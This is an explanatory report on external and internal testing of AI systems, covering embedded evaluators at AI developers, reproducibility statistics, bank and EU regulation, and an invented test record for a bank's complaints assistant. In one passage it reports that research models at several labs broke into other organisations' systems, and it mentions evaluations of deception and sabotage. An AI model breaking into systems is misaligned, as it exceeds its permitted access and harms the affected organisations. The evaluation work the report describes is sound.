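A developer can run tests that nobody else can. Its engineers can hold the batch, the GPU and the number format constant, so they can tell a rounding effect from a real change in the model. They have the weights, the logs and enough computing power to run one request 10,000 times, and they can start repairing a fault as soon as they find it. But the company profits from a good result, and the people who designed a test may not notice what it leaves out. Anthropic's engineers had this access in 2025, yet their checks missed three serving faults while users were complaining about the answers. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation."

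Banks already employ independent validators to challenge models that their colleagues have built or bought. These validators know how the model will be used better than its developer does. They have last year's complaints, and they know the escalation rules and that missing a bereavement does more harm than making a needless referral. But they work for the bank, and may face pressure to approve a model if managers have already announced a launch date. If the bank rents the model, they also can't see any more of the server than other customers can.

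An outside firm has less at stake in the results, and a consultancy that has tested twenty complaints assistants may also know which wordings cause problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says outside assessment would reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also says that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want is "notoriously difficult", and independence doesn't make that easier.

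The UK government wants more third-party AI assurance firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Third-party firms are still a fairly small part of that market, and the roadmap addresses their quality, skills and access to information. Quality is a problem for a buyer such as the bank, because a percentage alone doesn't show how thorough the testing was. One consultancy might run each complaint 50 times and check its judge model against human reviewers, while another runs each complaint once.

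A public regulator with the legal power to demand access can test a model without the developer's consent, which a consultancy can't do. In practice, much government testing has depended on consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British government institutes as voluntary. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law, including procurement rules, already provides the authority for more rigorous and continuing evaluation. Even with that authority, a public body has to compete with developers for specialists, and it can't examine every bank's assistant closely.

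### What each tester can measure

For the bank's rented assistant, access limits the possible tests roughly as follows. A public body's position depends on its legal powers.

| | Developer | Bank's validators | Outsider with a public interface | Outsider working inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a quota | Yes |
| Use real complaints and the bank's hidden instructions | If the bank shares them | Yes | If the bank shares them | If the bank shares them |
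| Fix the batch and the hardware | Yes | No | No | If the developer agrees |
| Confirm the model version | Yes | No | No | If the developer agrees |

An outsider with only a public interface can measure the spread of answers a customer would get, which is often what the bank most wants to know, but can't explain what causes it. If 4 answers in 50 are "no", the cause could be sampling, how requests were batched, or a faulty server that handled a few of them. The drift checks developed by Chauvin and colleagues can reveal that a model has changed, but finding no change doesn't confirm which version is running.

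Quotas also restrict outside testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one respondent said that evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps, such as a daily limit on tokens. Suppose a tester has 100 dangerous requests to try, a cap of 2,000 runs a day and one week before release. That allows 140 runs per request. If none of the 140 runs fails, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 2.1% for that request, with 95% confidence. A bank, for example, may want to rule out any rate above 0.1%.

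Testers also need to keep their test questions private, because if a developer keeps the questions and later trains on them, the next model's score will be too high. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that a workable arrangement has to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's unpublished tests. In another answer to the Future of Life Institute survey, a developer offers to keep no data from testing before release, but only on request and where technically feasible.

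### Rerunning someone else's test

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out what they want from outside assessors. In this scheme, an assessor can confirm a developer's own tests, check its safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise it lacks, for example in biology.

Confirmation can include replication, which means running the developer's test again. Assessors occasionally repeat a whole set of tests with identical prompts and scoring. More often they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. The forum's report says that replication often reveals coding errors, biased scoring, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, and effects of the temperature setting. Assessors need a near-identical version of the model and full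 documentation, including the exact prompts, but the report says these are often difficult to get.

The report also lists the models' nondeterminism as a source of "unavoidable variability". That overstates the problem, since a developer can remove most of the variation on its own servers with batch-invariant code and fixed seeds. The assessor can allow for whatever variation remains, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20% on a dangerous task, and its new model scores 19% with a standard error of 2 points. A rerun of the same size has its own random error, so it has about a 36% chance of scoring above 20% even if nobody made a mistake. A single rerun on the other side of the threshold is therefore a reason to do more runs, but it doesn't show that the developer made a mistake.

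Rerunning a bad test gives the same bad result. If none of the bank's 100 test complaints mentions a bereavement, a consultancy could reproduce the 70% score exactly and never notice the gap. To catch such problems, the Frontier Model Forum recommends methodology reviews, in which the assessor reads the test's design and asks whether it measures the right thing. One of its examples is a weapons test that might only measure general knowledge of microbiology. Such a review can't catch coding errors, because the assessor doesn't run anything.

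An assessor who uses different methods from the developer avoids repeating the developer's mistakes. Getting the same result with two methods is stronger evidence than getting it twice with one. But if the results differ, it can be hard to tell whether someone made an error or the two tests measured different things.

According to the forum's report, people inside a company can do this open-ended work if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. This supports the bank's use of its own validators. But a developer could also count its own staff as independent, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are.

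### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do damage inside the company during development. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers backed the idea of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Holz gives one reason for embedding them in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits them for reporting this, but points out that no one outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

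More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". The agreements developers have signed since fall between these two positions.

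Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic doesn't pay for their work. Under the publication terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

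OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them, and will see the models' unedited written reasoning.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
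|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI covers the computing costs |
| Limits on publication | No veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
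| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

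Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can publish what the team learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

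Anthropic's written terms look better, though they have varied between engagements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any of it, but made no redactions. That engagement began before the October announcement. For a review that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something.

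The bank can learn little from any of this about its complaints assistant. The published plans for the OpenAI pilots concern deception, sabotage and the monitoring of models in training. An embedded team could in principle measure how much outputs change with the batch or the hardware, but none of the four plans includes that as a goal.

### Can an embedded tester stay independent?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But METR is less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic invited it and could presumably stop inviting it, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Evaluators who depend on the company for desks, laptops and continued access have a reason to avoid conflict with it. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators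 can rely on after an unflattering report.

There is some evidence that an evaluator with deep access will disagree with the developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is a single, fairly mild disagreement, but a captured evaluator would probably have left it out.

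Deep access also makes a result harder to check. METR based its November review partly on non-public data, so readers can't repeat the analysis and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. One remedy, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, is to give a second evaluator the same access and publish any disagreement. This costs the developer more and means trusting another organisation with its secrets.

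Developers' worries about security have some basis. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its public systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the research organisation GovAI argues for embedding testers partly because having them work on the developer's premises and machines reduces this risk. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, whereas a six-week pilot covers only one short period.

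Access alone doesn't produce a good test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article from September 2026, makes the point in its title. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.)

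### Who pays, and who is liable

If the developer pays the tester, the tester has a reason to please the developer. METR avoids this by refusing donations from AI companies and their staff, and it can afford to. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donors who worry about catastrophic risk are unlikely to fund stability tests of complaints assistants, so the bank will have to pay for its own tests.

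The AI Evaluator Forum accepts some paid evaluations, but it rules out payment that depends on the findings and evaluators that do significant other business with the company. The bank could apply the same rules by agreeing a fixed fee in advance and hiring a firm that sells it nothing else. Some pressure would remain, because a firm that fails the assistant this year may not get next year's contract. The bank could reduce this pressure by appointing the firm for several years at once.

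Testers also face legal risks. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US telecommunications and information policy agency, noted that researchers could face claims for infringing copyright or breaking contracts or a service's terms of use. Several respondents to its consultation proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers from such claims when they study AI risks. Stanford HAI notes that companies can restrict users' accounts and that many block certain requests. A tester who sends a model 29,900 dangerous requests looks much like an attacker, so the bank's contract with its provider should give the tester written permission.

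Liability for a missed failure is harder to settle. Suppose the consultancy passes the assistant, which then gives a customer's address to a thief. If the consultancy owes nothing, it has little reason to pay for more than a handful of runs. If it owes the full loss, it may refuse the work or charge far more. And if a pass protects the bank from the customer's claim, the bank has a reason to look for the most lenient tester. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A sensible compromise would make testers liable if they didn't do the test they described, but not for every failure an honest test could miss.

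### Do two testers get the same answer?

ISO 5725, the standard behind the terms repeatability and reproducibility, gives a formula for how much results vary when different testers do the same test:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation when one tester repeats the test, and s_L is the standard deviation of the testers' underlying averages. The total, s_R, is the standard deviation a buyer should expect for a single result from a tester picked at random. If s_r is 1 point and s_L is 3 points, s_R is √(1 + 9), or 3.2 points. Because the squares add, the total depends mostly on the larger figure. Removing all the variation between one tester's runs would only reduce the total from 3.2 points to 3.0.

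With these figures, and assuming errors follow a bell curve, two results from the same tester will differ by less than 2.8 points 95% of the time. For two different testers, the limit is 8.8 points. So if the developer reports 85% and the consultancy finds 78%, the results don't necessarily conflict, though a bank that knew only the developer's repeatability would think they did.

To estimate s_L, several testers each run the test n times. The variance of their averages includes some run-to-run noise, so the analyst subtracts s_r²/n. Suppose s_r is 1 point, and three testers run the test four times each and average 80%, 83% and 86%. The variance of those averages is 9. Subtracting 1/4 leaves 8.75, so s_L is just under 3 points.

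However, two or three testers give only a very rough estimate of the spread of testers' averages. With two, the true spread could plausibly be from 0.45 to 32 times the observed spread. With eight, the range narrows to 0.66 to 2 times.

In a chemistry laboratory, much of s_L comes from instruments and handling. With language models, a lot of it comes from choices that testers could write down, such as the judge model and the hidden instructions, which reversed most of the consultancy's answers. Two testers who agree on the instructions, the judge model and the scoring rules should get much closer results. But they will also share any errors from the judge model, so the procedure could still be wrong even if a small s_L shows that it is clear.

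Government AI institutes have tested the same models together, mainly to improve their methods. In the first exercise of their international network, in November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. Later exercises covered safety in ten languages and the behaviour of agents. When teams work in different languages, a difference between their results could come from the language, the translation or the tester, so these exercises are a poor source for estimating s_L.

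Measuring the disagreement between testers directly wouldn't cost much in computing. Eight testers could each run the same 500 complaints five times on the same model version, working only from a written procedure. At 2p a run, the 20,000 runs would cost £400. A second round, with all the testers using the same judge model, would then show how much of the disagreement came from the judges.

### A commercial certificate

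A company can already buy an outside assessment of repeatability. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, offers its *AI Algorithm Reproducibility Program* to manufacturers whose products use AI, from cars to microwave ovens. It assesses whether the algorithm "repeatedly delivers consistent, specified results". A product that passes can carry a mark and appear in UL's public database of verified claims.

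The assessment covers the application's scope, a description of the dataset, the choice of performance measures, the controls in deployment and how the manufacturer tracks performance afterwards. All of these are worth checking, especially the tracking, because it can catch drift.

UL's public description leaves out most of what a buyer would need to interpret the mark, including the number of runs, the conditions, the variation allowed and the threshold for passing. It also leaves out whether testers change the inputs and whether the mark lapses when the manufacturer updates the algorithm. As far as a shopper can tell, an oven that gives the same result in 5 runs out of 5 could carry the same mark as one that does so in 5,000 out of 5,000. The name is also confusing, because showing reproducibility by ISO's definition would take at least two testers, and UL describes an assessment by one.

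UL may well give its clients these details, and a microwave oven's algorithm is probably much easier to test than a chatbot. But a narrow scope can make even a compulsory check ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the scope of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Splitting the work

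The bank could divide the testing among three parties. It could ask the developer for the results that depend on the server, such as how often answers change with the batch. Its own validators could write the test complaints, decide the correct answers and run the accuracy and rewording tests. An outside firm could then rerun part of the validators' work from the written instructions alone, without seeing the bank's scores.

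Suppose the validators and the outside firm each run the same 100 complaints five times. With the mix of complaints described earlier, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A gap of more than 2.8 points would be unlikely to come from chance alone. The firm's 500 runs would cost £10, and most of its fee would pay for finding out why the scores differ.

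## What supervisors ask for and what a test record should contain

Once the validators and the outside firm have explained any gap between their scores, the bank can show the result to its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it. A supervisor can set broad principles, such as testing in proportion to risk, and let each bank choose its own tests, or it can specify the tests and require every bank to report the results in the same format. American bank regulators currently take the first approach to AI, while some medical-device rules take the second.

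### Broad principles or specified tests

People who favour principles argue that no single test suits every system. A complaints assistant needs a test for missed bereavements, but that test would be useless for a fraud detector. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, takes this approach and gives organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own goals.

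Tests that supervisors specify also go out of date. If a supervisor had told every bank in 2024 to test at temperature zero, a bank using Claude Opus 5 couldn't comply today, because the model accepts only the default temperature. A published test may also get easier as developers train on its questions. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, but that banks still have to govern it.

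The main argument for specified tests is that they let a supervisor compare results. Suppose three banks each report that their assistant is "95% consistent". If one ran 20 complaints twice, another ran 400 complaints five times, and the third compared answers to reworded complaints, the supervisor can't tell which assistant is most consistent. A bank that designs its own test can also make it too easy, even unintentionally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that banks, vendors and regulators all describe AI agents in their own terms, which makes it hard for supervisors to compare banks or notice outliers.

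Small banks might prefer a specified test too, since following a procedure costs less than designing one. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the current US guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

A supervisor could combine the two approaches by letting the bank choose its tests but specifying what it must record. The bank could still concentrate on missed bereavements, and the supervisor could see how many complaints the bank used, how many times it ran each one and what counted as a pass.

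### US guidance for banks

For fifteen years, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance said banks should show that their models were accurate, robust and stable, and review each model at least once a year. It also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked.

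In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is less specific. Testing should show whether a model performs as intended, and should be more rigorous for complex or important models. A bank might try the model on data from a later period. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using a model before validation if it limits the model's use or watches it more closely. The agencies no longer set an interval for reviews. Their two-sentence section on documentation explains why records are useful but doesn't list what they should contain.

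The guidance also covers models that banks buy. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design, validate it and monitor its results.

None of this applies to the complaints assistant, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for such systems. Even for ordinary models, the agencies say that failing to follow the guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this with the word "alone", since the agencies can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

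The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By early December there was no sign that they had.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

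The OCC gave its examiners a framework in November, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so "super intelligence" here includes ordinary chatbots. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what could go wrong before how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

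Testing and documentation are two of the sixteen components of the OCC's supervisory framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A bank that reported only an average would therefore omit something its examiner might ask about. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework contains no enforceable standards, and two examiners could reasonably ask two banks for quite different evidence.

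### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The consistency requirement is very general and doesn't seem to demand identical outputs, since an assistant that is right on 90% of runs every month performs consistently even if individual answers vary.

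The complaints assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not systems that sort complaints. If the bank built a loan-approval system from the same model, the duty would apply.

For a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation that describes the testing procedures, the data and the measures of accuracy and robustness. It must include test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. These requirements come closer to a test record than anything in the US bank guidance, but they don't specify how many runs or which rewordings to test.

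Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, and AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing checks. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

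Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. A European standard on robustness is supposed to turn Article 15 into requirements a tester can check, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the duty. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide what "consistently" means for its own system and then judge whether it has passed.

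Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate, voluntary code of practice. According to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. The code broadly defines reproducible to mean that another team using the same data, code and test conditions would get consistent results. ISO's definition is stricter because the second tester also uses different equipment. Developers report to the EU's AI Office, so a bank that rents a model may never see the results.

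### A medical-device comparison

Supervisors' requirements can be very specific, as in the US medical-device rule for software that helps pathologists find suspicious areas on digital images of tissue. The manufacturer must run a precision study that measures how results vary across operators, on a single scanner, between scanners and between sites. The specimens must include difficult ones that are likely to come up in use.

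This closely follows ISO's design for separating repeatability from reproducibility. It works well because the devices all do roughly the same job on the same kind of image, and a scanner is an obvious source of variation. An equivalent study of a complaints assistant might vary the host, the tester and the wording. But a bank that uses the same model to write code would need a different study, and a regulator would struggle to design one for every use of a general-purpose model.

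### Guidance on method

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of more general advice for testers, NIST AI 800-2, with comments open until the end of March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network's July guide still links to the draft.

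In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers who tested agents under changed conditions argue that testers should measure reliability as a goal in its own right, alongside capability. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want reports to include how much each task's results vary, how rewording affects them, and the worst outcomes.

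NIST's approach makes sense for a tester who only wants an average score, because adding new questions usually improves that estimate more than extra runs do. But a bank that wants to know how often customers get conflicting answers needs the Princeton approach.

The researchers also suggest that testers state whether a person will check the outputs, because 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant that advises staff but not for one that acts alone. They found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can badly distort reliability scores, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Testers should therefore also record who decided the right answers.

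The International Network's guide is the most practical of these documents. The network's members are nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, plus the EU. The guide tells outside testers to run each item several times, report the uncertainty, and validate any judge model against human judgements on a representative sample. Testers should keep full logs from both the model and the judge, and record the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code.

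The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune a prompt and the other 20% to 30% for the final test, so that the prompt isn't tuned on the questions that produce the final score. A bank with 500 complaints would then have as few as 100 left for the final test. With the mix of complaints in the earlier example and one run each, the standard error for new complaints would be 4.6 points instead of 2.0. A footnote in the guide calls the percentages for the split a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. The bank could sensibly tune its prompt on 50 complaints and keep the other 450 for the final test.

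The guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it can't serve as a complete standard for the bank's assistant. It also doesn't set a number of runs, so the tester has to choose one.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose something closer to a standard record. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC who now works with MLCommons, the nonprofit sponsoring the project. Their September 2026 working draft proposes an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent a bank deploys. The Profile covers the whole deployment, including the model version, tools, permissions, host and owner, so two banks using the same model would need separate Profiles.

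Each Profile makes a claim about the deployment, D, that a test could disprove. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of that claim as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how much the agent does without a person, from T0 to T4. O is the setting it works in. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls on it. If the bank's assistant only gives advice, it is at T0, where a person carries out the task. Its setting is retail complaints. It may read files, analyse them, draft text and make recommendations, but may not contact customers or move money. Its controls include read-only access to customer files and a log of every request it makes.

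The level of autonomy depends on what people do in practice. Suppose the bank later lets the assistant escalate complaints itself, but only after staff approve each one. Formally, this is T2. If the log shows that staff approve every proposal within two seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the assistant as T3, the level at which it handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. They suggest testing whether staff notice errors by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, which the system blocks before it takes effect.

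Before starting the runs, the bank also has to set minimum results, which the draft calls floors. If the assistant fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the Profile, however good the average performance. The draft also rules out a composite score, because a good average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the assistant scores 99% for accuracy on ordinary complaints, 98% for consistency between runs, 97% for stability under rewording and 66% for accuracy on complaints that mention a bereavement. The average is 90%, but the assistant mishandles about a third of the complaints that mention a bereavement.

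A Profile also includes a rating of how good its evidence is. At Level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The bank can reach different levels for T, O, A and C, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an outside firm has verified which actions the agent can take, but the bank has only asserted that the controls exist, the Profile is Level 1. Every Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it.

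The proposal lets banks choose the floors and the number of runs, so a bank could set low floors, run each scenario three times and still issue a Level 2 Profile. A supervisor would have to read the floors as well as the level. A Level 1 Profile could also look more official than it deserves, although the draft requires a label saying that it is self-reported.

### A filled-in test record

The record below is for an invented assistant at an invented bank. It sets floors in advance, as Hsu and colleagues propose, and includes the settings and judge checks that the International Network recommends. It also shows how results vary within each complaint, as the Princeton researchers suggest. All ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

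| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reads a complaint, advises staff whether to escalate it and drafts a reply. Staff make the decision and send the reply. |
| Model and host | Model M, version of 14 September 2026, in a 16-bit format on Provider P's servers. Hidden instructions version 12, escalation rules version 7. |
| Settings | Temperature 1 (the default), no seed, a new conversation for every run. |
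| Dates | Validators set the minimum results on 12 October 2026 and ran the tests from 2 to 8 November. |
| Items | 400 complaints chosen at random from the past year, and 100 others that mention a bereavement and require escalation. Two specialists agreed on the right answers. Nobody used these complaints to adjust the assistant. |
| Runs | Five per complaint, plus a second set of five on the 400 to measure ordinary variation. |
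| Perturbations | One rewording of each of the 400 complaints, checked by two people and run five times. In 100 further runs, the rules database returned only half the rules. |
| Accuracy | 90% (87% to 93%). Minimum: lower end of the range at least 85%. Passed. |
| Consistency | Two runs of the same complaint agreed 95% of the time. The assistant was right every time on 333 complaints, wrong every time on 22 and mixed on 45. |
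| Bereavement | Right in 78% of runs (71% to 85%). Wrong every time on 14 of the 100 complaints. Minimum: 95%. Failed. |
| Rewording | The majority answer changed on 32 of the 400 complaints, compared with 8 when validators reran the original text. Maximum: 40. Passed. |
| Missing rules | The assistant reported a problem in 61 runs and gave a verdict without comment in 39. No minimum set. |
| Requests for addresses | 300 different messages from imaginary thieves, one run each. No draft reply disclosed an address, which rules out a rate above 1% on such messages. Maximum: no disclosures. Passed. |
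| Worst case | In all five runs, the assistant advised against escalating a complaint from a widow who couldn't pay for a funeral because the bank had frozen her account. |
| Judge checks | A judge model sorted the replies into "escalate" and "don't escalate". Two staff members read 200 and agreed with it on 196. All four errors were replies that said to escalate only if the customer asked, which the judge counted as "escalate". |
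| Tester | The bank's validators, who didn't build the assistant. An outside firm reran 100 complaints and scored 90%, against the validators' 91% on the same complaints. |
| Retest triggers | A new model version, host, number format, set of instructions, tool or rule, or a confirmed drift alarm. Otherwise November 2027. |
| Decision | Pilot only, because the assistant failed one minimum. Staff record their own decision before they see the assistant's advice. |

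The sample for the accuracy range is the 400 complaints, not the 2,000 runs. The complaints' average scores have a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the standard error is 26/√400, or 1.3 points, and the range is 2.6 points either side of 90%.

The validators' 6,900 runs would cost £138 at 2p each. Most of the expense would be the time specialists and staff spend agreeing on the answers, checking the rewordings and reading the replies.

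### How a supervisor would use the record

The entry for the model and host is the easiest to check. The supervisor asks for a day of logs from the pilot and compares them with the record. If the live assistant runs in an 8-bit format, the bank has tested a different version from the one its staff are using. The difference could matter, judging by the scores of the compressed versions of gpt-oss-120B.

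The minimum results show what the bank considered acceptable before it knew the scores. The bank set a minimum of 95% for bereavement complaints, and the assistant scored 78%. If the bank reports a pass in January against a minimum of 75%, the supervisor can ask why it lowered the standard. The supervisor can also look for minimums that the bank never set. In this record, the assistant gave a verdict in 39 of 100 runs without mentioning that half the rules were missing, and the bank had not decided beforehand whether that was acceptable.

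The supervisor can use the judge checks to work out which way the scores might be wrong. The judge was wrong in 2% of the checks, and all four errors made the assistant look as if it had escalated a complaint when it hadn't. If the judge misreads 2% of the replies to bereavement complaints in the same way, the true score is about 76%. The assistant fails either way, but if it scored 96% after a repair, the same error could turn a fail into a pass, because the floor is 95%. That group has only 500 replies, so the supervisor could ask staff to read them all.

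### What "95% consistent" would hide

If the bank had told the supervisor only that its assistant was "95% consistent", the supervisor would not have known how often it was wrong. The figure is true of the 400 ordinary complaints, but the assistant got 22 of them wrong in all five runs, and those count as perfectly consistent. On the bereavement complaints, two runs agreed about 90% of the time even though the assistant was wrong in more than a fifth of runs. The figure also leaves out the effects of rewording and missing rules.

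The supervisor also wouldn't know how the bank had calculated the figure. The same 2,000 runs of the ordinary complaints give three different percentages, and a bank could fairly call any of them consistency.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complaints with the same answer in all five runs | 89% |
| Pairs of runs on the same complaint that agree | 95% |
| Runs that match the complaint's most common answer | 97% |

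Two banks with identical assistants could therefore report 89% and 97%. The first measure also tends to fall as the number of runs rises, because each extra run is another chance for a different answer. A bank that ran each complaint 50 times could easily report a lower figure than a bank with a less steady assistant that ran each complaint twice.
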